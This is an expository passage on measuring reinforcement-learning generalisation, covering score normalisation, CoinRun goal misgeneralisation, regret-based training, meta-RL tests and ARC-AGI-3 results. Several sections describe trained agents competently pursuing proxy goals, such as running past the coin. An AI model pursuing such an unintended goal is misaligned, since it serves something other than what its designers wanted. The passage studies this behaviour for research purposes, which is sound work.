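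Witty and colleagues measured their Amidar edits by comparing the activity of the network's last layer in test and training states. The agent did worst in the test states farthest from the training ones. This distance helps to explain failures, but it can't serve as a common scale because the same states would be at different distances for another agent. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in HackAtari, where the lack of a standard scale of difficulty makes it hard to interpret the size of a drop in score.

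### Editing the state

To change one latent variable, an experimenter needs access to it. Blüml and colleagues edited the Atari games' memory because the source code is proprietary, so they had to work out what individual memory cells do. To freeze the opponent in Pong, for example, they had to identify the cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed.

Without such access, an experimenter can still let a person or another agent play the first part of an episode, as in some of the Amidar tests. But several latent variables then change together, so it is unclear which change caused a failure.

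Editing can create states that play could never produce, but that alone doesn't make them unfair tests. Witty and colleagues give the example of a grid world where every move takes the agent one column to the right. The agent can never enter the top left corner from its fixed start, but placing it there is still a fair test because the rules determine what happens next and the agent can still reach the goal.

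Other edits make the task impossible, such as moving the room's key into the border wall, even though the renderer can still draw the room. It is therefore worth checking that the dynamics are defined for the edited state and that some policy can still finish the task. Witty and colleagues also advise choosing edits that resemble the variation an agent will meet in use. A failure in a state that will never occur may reveal something about what the agent learned, but it has little practical importance.

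### How much reward was available?

Suppose an agent scores 90 where 100 is possible, and 60 after a change that leaves only 65 possible. Its raw score has fallen by a third, but its share of the possible score has risen from 90% to 92%. Its regret has halved, from 10 to 5. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define regret as the shortfall from the optimal return in the same context:

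$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} R_\theta(\pi') - R_\theta(\pi)$$

The share measures skill better than regret does, but regret is the better measure of how many points a failure loses. One can worsen while the other improves. If the best possible score after another change were 20 points and the agent scored 12, its share would fall to 60%, but its regret would improve from 10 to 8.

Both require the optimal return. In the room, a program can calculate it exactly by finding the shortest route, which is easy because once the key and exit are in place, there are at most 72 combinations of where the agent is and whether it has the key. In a video game the optimal return is usually unknown, so researchers compare the agent with a different reference. The table shows several comparisons for the agent whose score fell from 90 to 60 (all figures are invented).

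| Yardstick | Its score before | Its score after | The agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Falls by 33% |
| Random player | 10 | 5 | Lead over random falls by 31% |
| Agent retrained after the change | 90 | 50 | Rises from 100% to 120% |
| Human players | 75 | 60 | Falls from 120% to 100% |
| Computed optimum | 100 | 65 | Rises from 90% to 92% |

Blüml and colleagues use random players to correct for points that need no skill. If $M$ and $R$ are the agent's and the random player's scores in the original game, and $M'$ and $R'$ are their scores in the variation, the change in performance is

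$$\frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

This doesn't correct for a lower maximum, so the agent in the table still appears to lose 31%. Blüml and colleagues also scale agents' scores by those of professional game testers, but the testers played the original games, so this scaling doesn't correct for a change in the available reward either.

#### Retrained agents

A retrained agent's score is only a lower bound on what is achievable after the change, so dividing by it tends to overstate how well the agent under test copes. For example, the Amidar agent retrained with enemies removed reached only 14% of the normal score, so an agent that had lost 86% of its score would get a ratio of 1. The comparison is more reliable when the retrained agent does well and the original one fails, because we then know the changed task wasn't too hard. It also takes a lot of compute, because each edit needs a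 new training run.

#### Human players

Human players' scores can show whether a variation is easier without anyone calculating its optimum, as they did in most of the HackAtari games. But the scores also reflect fatigue and experience with other games. In Ms. Pac-Man, most people's scores fell slightly between practice and the first test, before the maze changed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that fatigue and habits that suited only the original maze contributed to the drop after the change.

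#### Value estimates

Witty and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring value error, the difference between an agent's predicted and actual return. In a state where no policy can earn anything, we learn nothing about the agent from a score of zero, but a prediction of zero suggests that it has recognised the situation. An agent may also predict its own failure accurately, so a small value error isn't enough to show generalisation. Their definition requires both an accurate estimate and a return close to the optimum.

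A failure is best measured against the optimum when a program can compute it. Otherwise, the failure is more convincing if it shows up against several standards.

### The moved coin

Even a well-chosen measure doesn't show how an agent failed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) changed one latent variable in CoinRun, the position of the coin. Their agents kept their skill but used it to reach the wrong place.

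Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. During training, the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the far right of the level, as in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The levels varied enough for the agents to learn to run, jump and avoid enemies in layouts they had never seen. In the test, the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

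It still picked up many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. That looks like a moderate success until one compares it with a crude policy that only moves right, with random jumps, which got the coin in 55.50%. On a scale where the crude policy scores 0 and a policy that gets every coin scores 1, the trained agent scored

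$$\frac{59.13 - 55.50}{100 - 55.50} \approx 0.08$$

Armstrong and colleagues think even this small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which was how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent ran into the visible coin somewhat more often than that, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

### Lost capability or a different goal?

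Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. In slides about the work, they illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the agent's images. In CoinRun, they measured the two failures separately, counting an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure and one that reached the end of the level without the coin as goal misgeneralisation.

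By this standard, the Amidar agent that stood still had lost its capability. The robot arms that reached for an object's old position are harder to classify, because an arm that repeats a memorised movement looks the same as one that aims for the old position. Starting the arm from a different pose can distinguish these cases, since an arm aiming for the old position should still reach it. Many robot policies failed badly from new starting poses, which suggests that memorised movements were at least part of the problem.

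#### A formal test

Langosco and colleagues' definition turns the distinction into a comparison of probabilities. Let $\tau$ be the path that the agent took. One hypothesis is that the path served some goal $g$, and the other is that it came from a fixed table of reactions $d$, which the paper calls a device. Averaging over all the goals and all the devices gives

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_g p(\tau \mid g)\,\eta(g), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

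where $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or device. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

The experiment used a 20 by 20 grid. A goal was any cell the agent might be heading for, and a device chose its move from what lay directly in front of it. Lower numbers in the middle columns of the table mean a better explanation of the path.

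| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it served a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

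The test classified all four correctly. But the researchers generated the paths by rule, not from trained networks, so the result supports the definition more than its practical use. Langosco and colleagues say that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

#### Which wrong goal?

"Go to the end of the level" could mean moving right or touching the end wall, which lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary level. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right.

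Across 950 images, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave much higher estimates at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the episodes with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent went through it. The agent's actions and its value estimates therefore fitted two different goals, neither of which was the coin. This is a reason to be careful with the word "goal", because a single network may not have just one.

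#### How bad is the failure?

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than lost capability, because a capable agent can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad states. Their definition requires a low test reward but doesn't specify how low. Comparing the reward with the optimum wouldn't settle this, since an agent that scores far below the optimum can still be better than no agent.

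Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two other reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the expected return of a very simple random sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences, for example one in which every state is equally likely. One can express the harm that an agent with value $V$ does as

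$$\frac{V^{\emptyset} - V}{V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp}}$$

Suppose a kitchen is worth 100 without a robot, 160 with a perfect one, and 10 if its contents are arranged arbitrarily. A robot that achieves 110 is far from optimal but still useful. One that breaks a plate and achieves 95 has a harm score of (100 − 95)/(100 − 10), or about 6%. One that throws everything in the kitchen into the bin and achieves 15 has a harm score of 94%. In CoinRun, an agent that misses the coin earns zero, the same as no agent at all, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism without showing that it can make things worse than having no agent.

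### Why the training data can't settle the goal

On every training level, the coin is at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward whatever the agent does. As with a wall colour that never varies, the training data don't favour either goal, even though there is a policy that is optimal wherever the coin is (unchanged optimality).

In that case the network and the training algorithm determine the result. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy for the intended goal when the proxy depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. They illustrate frequent feedback with a maze in which an agent needs a key to open each chest and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out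 of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

Sometimes the intended goal is unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek yellow things or lines, and the training rewards do not specify which.

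#### When a few levels separate the goals

A few training levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy may not be enough to rule out a policy that pursues the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguish the goals. A policy that is optimal for the proxy on every level loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the optimum. If training can end with any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, it may end with this one when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

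For example, suppose 1% of training levels distinguish the goals and training stops within 0.02 of the optimum. If 95% of levels in deployment distinguish them, and the proxy policy loses more than 0.5 on each of those levels, its average return in deployment is more than 0.475 below the optimum. The theorem shows only that such a failure is possible.

Varying the goal's position in a few training levels can help a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent could then reach coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then enlarged the region in which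 the cheese could appear. But these agents used the cheese's usual location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

#### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend letting an adversary choose the training levels to maximise the agent's regret. If the agent runs past the coin, the adversary picks levels where the coin is elsewhere, until running past it is no longer a good strategy. Assuming that the agent can observe which level it is in, they prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for any distribution over the same levels. In their grid-world experiments, domain randomisation led to goal misgeneralisation. Methods based on regret were less prone to it, although they sometimes failed too.

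The approach needs a simulator that can produce the distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in them. It also needs each level's optimal return, or an estimate of it, so it has the same difficulty as normalising test scores.

#### Asking a person

Armstrong and colleagues got the missing information from a person instead. They used ACE, a proprietary algorithm owned by the company where several of them worked. ACE collected images from 50 test levels without receiving any reward, then produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end. A person looked at one typical image for each and chose the right one, which provided a single bit of information. After 100,000 further steps of training on the test levels with the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that used the average of the two candidates,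 without the person's choice, got it in 65.42%. On a scale where the crude policy scores 0 and getting every coin scores 1, these results are 0.36 and 0.22, compared with 0.08 for the standard agent. This isn't a zero-shot result, because ACE had trained on levels with moved coins.

### Predicting what an agent will pursue

If the training rewards don't determine an agent's goal, we might still be able to predict it from the agent's training history. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this with agents that learned one goal, or two in sequence.

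Each agent moved through mazes of 8 by 8 cells, which it received as images of 128 by 128 pixels. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. The goal was one of 12 objects, each combining a colour (black, red or blue) with a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). After 3 million steps of PPO, copies of each agent trained for another 3 million steps on a second goal. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Brown and Young added agents that trained with a distracting object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

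The test mazes contained two objects instead of one. Adding green and two new shapes gave 24 possible objects, or 276 pairs. For every agent and every pair, Brown and Young ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any. For instance, a choice between a red diamond and a blue cross separates the colour and shape of a red cross, just as moving the coin separates it from the end of the level.

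The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects.

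#### What made a feature dominate

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross was the strongest feature, and black was the weakest. Black was also the colour of the maze walls. Earlier research had found a similar preference for shape in convolutional networks, which these agents also used.

The preference wasn't universal. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. This may be why Langosco and colleagues' agent could choose a yellow gem over a red line. Which feature an agent prefers seems to depend on the particular colour and shape, as well as on a general preference for one kind of feature.

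#### How early goals persisted

An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Across all two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal kept much of their influence.

If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and its preference for the new feature developed less. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Presumably it could already find the second goal by its colour, so it had little need to learn the shape. Brown and Young saw a clear effect of training order when the goals shared a feature, but no strong effect when they had nothing in common.

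#### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, called latent policy gradients, simulates training with a very small model. An object's features form a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros, with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. Ten numbers $w$ describe the agent, in place of the 4.8 million in its network. The object's value to the agent is

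$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where the matrix $S$ sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. Given objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

and the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

For each stage of training, the method adjusts $w$ to raise the probability of reaching that stage's goal. It also adds a bonus, with weight $\tau$, for remaining undecided, so the goal's value $v_g$ stops growing at $1/\tau$. With no distracting object, enough steps of this kind would change $w$ to

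$$w + \frac{1/\tau - v_g}{\|S^{\top}\phi_g\|^2}\, S^{\top}\phi_g$$

where $\phi_g$ lists the goal's features.

A simple case reproduces the main findings. Let all features be equally strong and independent, so that $S$ has no effect. Let every value start at 0 and let $1/\tau = 2$. Training on a red diamond then gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. In a second stage on a red cross, the goal starts with a value of 1 from its colour, and red and cross share the remaining 1 equally.

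| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, diamond keeps its value, red becomes stronger, and cross gets only half the value it gets from training on a red cross alone. Reversing the order swaps the values of diamond and cross. If the goals were a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features would end with a value of 1 in either order.

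In the fitted model, the strengths of the real features were 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. This matches the agents' behaviour, because cross outweighs red and red outweighs diamond.

#### How accurate the predictions were

All 298 agents share the model's 57 adjustable parameters, which are 55 in $S$, plus $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$. The table compares the model with simpler versions. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, and 0 would be perfect. The last two columns show how frequently each method correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, with and without the episodes in which the agent reached neither.

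| Method | Loss | Correct, all episodes | Correct, only episodes that reached an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Same, ignoring the order of training | 0.153 | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| Equal probabilities for every outcome | 0.368 | – | – |

Leaving out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object can't change which object it reached more often. The lower accuracy in the last column presumably comes from counting more pairs. For example, if an agent reached one object in 3% of all episodes and the other in 1%, the 2-point difference is a near-tie, but when only the episodes in which it reached an object are counted, the split is 75% to 25%.

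Any method that adds up separate values for an object's features would have a loss of at least 0.125 on these data. The model therefore made about 89% of the improvement over equal probabilities that such a method could make. It did almost as well on training sequences it had not been fitted to, with a loss of 0.153. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its loss on agents with two stages was 0.185, about half that of equal probabilities.

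Using only the last stage made the predictions clearly worse, so an agent's earlier goals matter. Ignoring the order of the stages barely affected the predictions. Brown and Young conclude that the effects of order are real but account for little of the overall variation, and that their model may not fully capture these effects.

The study used one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. The strengths in $S$ come from the agents' choices in the test mazes. The method can therefore predict the result of a new training sequence in a setting that researchers have already tested extensively, but not what an agent will pursue in an entirely new setting.

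## What does a score on a distribution of tasks show?

A meta-learning score is an average over a chosen set of tasks, so it depends on that choice as well as on the agent. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of its attempts on familiar tasks and 5% on novel ones. On a test with 90 familiar tasks and 10 novel ones, it averages 86%, which doesn't show that it nearly always fails on novel tasks. With 50 of each, the same agent averages 50%. Another agent that succeeds 80% of the time on both kinds would score lower than the first agent on the 90–10 test but much higher on the 50–50 test.

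### Test tasks that never occur in training

Most studies of meta-reinforcement learning draw their training and test tasks from the same distribution. Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, argue that such tests show little about how an agent copes when the tasks change. A good score may show only that the agent can interpolate between tasks it has practised. They therefore built tests from tasks that could not occur in training.

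One experiment used a grid of 7 by 7 cells with a goal that the agent couldn't see. In training, the goal was in one of 18 cells, some near the start and some at the edge. In testing, it was in one of 27 other cells. The agent received a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and −0.1 for any other step. It had four episodes of 30 steps in each task, and needed more than one episode to visit every cell.

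Their method, Latent Dynamics Mixture, gives the agent practice on imaginary tasks:

1. Fourteen copies of the agent each explore a real training task, and an encoder summarises each copy's experience as a code $m_i$.
2. The method mixes the codes into one for a task that doesn't exist.
3. A decoder predicts the rewards that this imaginary task would give.
4. Two more copies train on the predicted rewards. All sixteen share one policy.

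The mixture is

$$\hat m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i m_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \beta d_i - \frac{\beta - 1}{n}$$

where the $d_i$ are random fractions that add up to 1. Take two tasks in which a robot must run at speeds of 0 and 3, and suppose that the codes behave like the speeds themselves. With $\beta = 1$, the imaginary speeds lie between 0 and 3. With $\beta = 2$, they range from −1.5 to 4.5.

The decoder tends to memorise which cells held goals in training and ignore the code. To prevent this, Lee and Chung randomly hide most of the decoder's information about the agent's position. Without this step, the method was barely better than RL².

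By the fourth episode, the new method did as well on the training goals as RL² and variBAD, a related method that estimates the task explicitly, so a test on those goals alone would have ranked all three equal. On the 27 test goals, the new method reached 19 on average, while variBAD failed on most. RL² did well on the test goals early in training, then got worse as it overfitted.

Lee and Chung also split three standard simulated robot tasks:

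| Task | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot runs in a target direction | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
| Four-legged robot finds a hidden goal | Distance of 0–1 or 2.5–3 | Distance of 1.75 |
| Two-legged robot runs at a target speed | 0–0.5 or 3–3.5 | Five speeds from 0.75 to 2.75 |

The new method had the highest test return in all three, except for agents trained on the whole range. But every test value lies between training values, so these tests measure interpolation, though across a wide gap. In another grid, some test goals lay outside the training region. Raising $\beta$ improved the agent's returns on those goals but lowered them on goals between the training ones. So a designer must know something about the test tasks to choose $\beta$ well.

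### How wide is a distribution?

A wider distribution usually makes a harder test, but researchers have no agreed way to measure width. Counting tasks doesn't work, because one short rule, "fetch the key, then go to the exit", covers all 428,400 starting configurations of the key-and-exit room. The corridor has only two kinds of buttons, but they require opposite actions. Counting the settings that vary doesn't work either, because a setting may not affect what the agent should do.

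A more promising idea is to ask how much of the solution to one task carries over to another. The designers of ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games, used a rule of this kind, which the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes in *ARC-AGI-3*. Let $\ell(A)$ and $\ell(B)$ be the lengths of programs that solve games $A$ and $B$, and $\ell(A,B)$ the length of a single program that solves both. The games are probably too similar if

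$$\ell(A,B) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ell(A) + \ell(B)\big)$$

The rule counts even very similar games as distinct. If each game has a 100-line solution and the two share 90 lines, a joint program needs 110 lines. That is 45% shorter than the two separate programs combined, so the games count as distinct. If all the programs are as short as possible, the joint program can't be shorter than the program for either game alone, so the rule rejects only pairs with essentially the same solution. The result also depends on the programming language and on how hard someone looks for a short solution.

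Without a good measure of a task distribution's width, a paper is more informative if it states what differs between training and test tasks and reports a separate score for each kind of difference.

### Scoring millions of unequal games

With XLand, introduced in 2021, DeepMind tried to create a very wide distribution of tasks. XLand generates three-dimensional worlds with ramps, movable objects and other players, and combines simple relations into goals. In hide-and-seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's is to stay unseen. The last generation of agents trained on about 3.4 million tasks, made from 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

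DeepMind kept a set of games out of training to test its agents on, including hand-written ones such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents played them with no further training and earned some reward in nearly all of them. Some skills carried over only partly. For instance, the agents could build a ramp to climb to a higher level but often failed to use one to cross a gap.

The test games were new, but DeepMind described their goals in the same language as the training goals. That language covers relations that hold at a given moment, such as a cube being near a pyramid. It can't express a goal that depends on the past, such as touching the same cube twice, so no XLand score shows how an agent would handle one. The agents also received their goal as an input, so they had to work out how to achieve it in an unfamiliar world, but not what it was.

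Rewards in such varied games aren't comparable because the maximum differs from game to game, and nobody can calculate it for millions of games. DeepMind instead compared each agent's score with what a population of trained agents could achieve in the same game. If the population manages 40 points in one game and 1,000 in another, an agent that earns 30 and 300 gets normalised scores of 75% and 30%. These scores can change as the population improves. If better agents reach 60 points in the first game, the same 30 points give a normalised score of only 50%.

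DeepMind looked at the percentiles of the normalised scores because an average can hide failures. In the example with 90 familiar and 10 novel tasks, the agent's median score is 95%, but its score at the fifth percentile is 5%. DeepMind ranked one agent above another if it scored at least as high at every percentile and higher at one or more. This comparison is fairer than an average, but it leaves many pairs unranked because each agent in the pair scores higher at some percentiles.

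### How the adaptation budget can reverse a ranking

The ranking of two agents can also reverse when the test allows more episodes. In the invented example below, agent A uses a fixed policy and scores 70 in every episode. Agent B scores 20 in its first episode, because it starts by exploring, and gains 8 points in each later episode.

| Agent | First episode | Tenth episode | Average over ten episodes |
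|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 92 | 56 |

B overtakes A in the eighth episode, so the ranking of the same two agents depends on which episodes count and how long the trial lasts. If only the tenth episode counts, B wins by 22 points, but if all ten count, A wins by 14. If the trial continues for another ten episodes and B stays at 92, B's average over all twenty rises to 74 and B wins.

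The right budget therefore depends on the intended use. A household robot might get a week to learn its owner's kitchen, while an agent driving on an icy road may get only seconds. When the use isn't known, a curve of the score in each episode is more informative than a single number.

Published results are hard to compare because methods get different numbers of episodes per task. Packer and colleagues, like Alver and Precup, gave RL² two episodes per task. In Lee and Chung's experiments, most methods had four episodes in the grid, but two that adapt by gradient steps had 20.

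### Improvement or a good first guess?

A high score after practice doesn't show that the agent learned from the practice, because it may have started with a policy that suits most tasks. In the table, A scored no higher in the tenth episode than in the first, while B gained 72 of its 92 points during the trial.

Comparing the first and last episodes can still mislead, because an agent may adapt within a few steps. In Lee and Chung's robot tasks, the reward at every step reveals the target, and their agent did almost as well in the first episode as in the last. In the grid, where it had to search for the goal, it did much worse in the first episode than in the last.

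Experimenters can find out more by controlling what the agent knows. In the reversed-buttons corridor, an agent that tests a button once and then remembers the result needs 3.1 steps on average over ten episodes.

- **Erase its memory between episodes.** It must test the button every time, so its average rises to 4. If the average had stayed at 3.1, the agent couldn't have been relying on earlier episodes.
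- **Reveal the context.** Its average falls to 3, so finding out which buttons it has costs 0.1 steps per episode.
- **Give it a memory from the wrong task.** If it remembers normal buttons and the buttons are reversed, it needs 5 steps in the next episode instead of 3.

It would also be suspicious if an agent needed only 3 steps in its first episode in both kinds of corridor. It would have to be able to tell the two apart from the start, perhaps by a detail of the image that differs between them.

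### Does algorithm distillation learn how to learn?

These controls can show that an agent uses its experience, but not whether it has learned a general way of learning. It may only have learned to recognise which of a few familiar tasks it faces. Researchers have disagreed about this for algorithm distillation, which Michael Laskin, Luyu Wang and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022.

Algorithm distillation records everything an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm does while it learns many separate tasks, from its first attempts until it performs well. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, then trains to predict the algorithm's next action from a stretch of this record that covers several episodes. In a new task, the transformer chooses the actions itself, and its returns rise from one episode to the next even though its weights stay fixed. A transformer trained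 only on the records of experts didn't improve in this way.

The DeepMind team described the result as in-context reinforcement learning, meaning that the network learns from the experience in its input. A sceptic could argue that the network may have learned a strategy that suits particular tasks rather than a general learning algorithm. One set of tasks used a dark room of 9 by 9 cells with a hidden goal. Only the goal's position varied, so there were 81 possible tasks. To improve at these, the network just has to wander until it finds a reward and then go back to the same place.

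A defender can reply that the test goals were not among the training goals, so the network couldn't have memorised routes to them. Reinforcement learning also ordinarily means working out from rewards which actions are best. The team's experiment with slot machines is better evidence. The best machine was usually odd-numbered in training and usually even-numbered in the test. The network still found it, although a habit of trying the machines that usually won in training would have failed.

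The reply rebuts the charge of memorisation, but doesn't show that the method would work on very different tasks. The tasks in each family differed in where the reward was, not in how actions worked. A harder test would swap the controls in the dark room, a change the agent never encountered in training. A general learner should recover, perhaps slowly, while an agent that had learned only to search for goals might never recover.

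Fan Wang and colleagues addressed the lack of variety in 2025 with AnyMDP, which generates decision problems with random dynamics and rewards, so that the tasks share little structure an agent could recognise. After training on enough of these tasks, their agent could learn tasks unlike those it had trained on, but it took longer to adapt. This is expected, because an agent that can assume less about its task has more to learn. A short adaptation budget therefore favours agents that recognise familiar tasks, and a test of general learning needs a longer one.

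### ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the agent has to discover even the goal of each game, because the instructions say only that it is playing a game and should try to win. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The agent can press up to five keys, undo its last action or select a cell, though not every game allows all of these.

The agent must work out which groups of cells are objects, what each action does to them and what completes a level, and then plan how to complete it. The games rely on simple ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules that the player has discovered.

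Most of the agents are large language models. Their weights don't change during a game, so they can adapt only through the information they carry from one move to the next, as RL² does.

#### A score for learning quickly

A level's score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If a person needs $h$ actions and the agent needs $a$, the agent scores

$$\Big(\frac{h}{a}\Big)^2$$

with a small bonus for beating the person. If a person needs 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The test normally ends at about five times the human number. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games. Exploration counts from the first move, so the agent has no free practice.

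This rule can also reverse a ranking. A preview contest in 2025 ranked agents by how many levels they completed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists StochasticGoose as the winner, with 18 levels and a score of 12.58%. StochasticGoose searched by brute force, concentrating on actions that changed the picture, and this approach did badly once scores depended on the number of actions.

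For the human standard, ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game if at least two of them finished every level. So people can solve 100% of the games, but an average person may not be able to. The value of $h$ comes from a player ranked in the middle of those who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck.

#### Keeping the test games unfamiliar

The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models and half are for its competition. It made the private games harder and different from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less.

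In one experiment, researchers studied three of the public games and then built harnesses, which are software that runs around an existing model. With one such harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, compared with 0.0% without it. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that a harness made for known games doesn't reliably help with unknown ones.

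High scores on the public games therefore call for caution. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema and 13.33% without it. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues replayed it with a stronger setting or model and kept the better result. Even so, a program that predicts the game's next picture is good evidence that the model has worked out the rules.

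#### How scores rose in 2026

The table gives commercial models' percentage scores on the private games. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
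| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Tufa Labs, the group behind StochasticGoose, won the 2026 competition with 72.56%.

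Comparing the last two columns is like running the memory control in the corridor, except that the standard set-up restricts memory instead of erasing it. In July, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it kept its reasoning and compressed long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings. A model that can learn may therefore score low in the standard set-up because it can't keep what it has learned.

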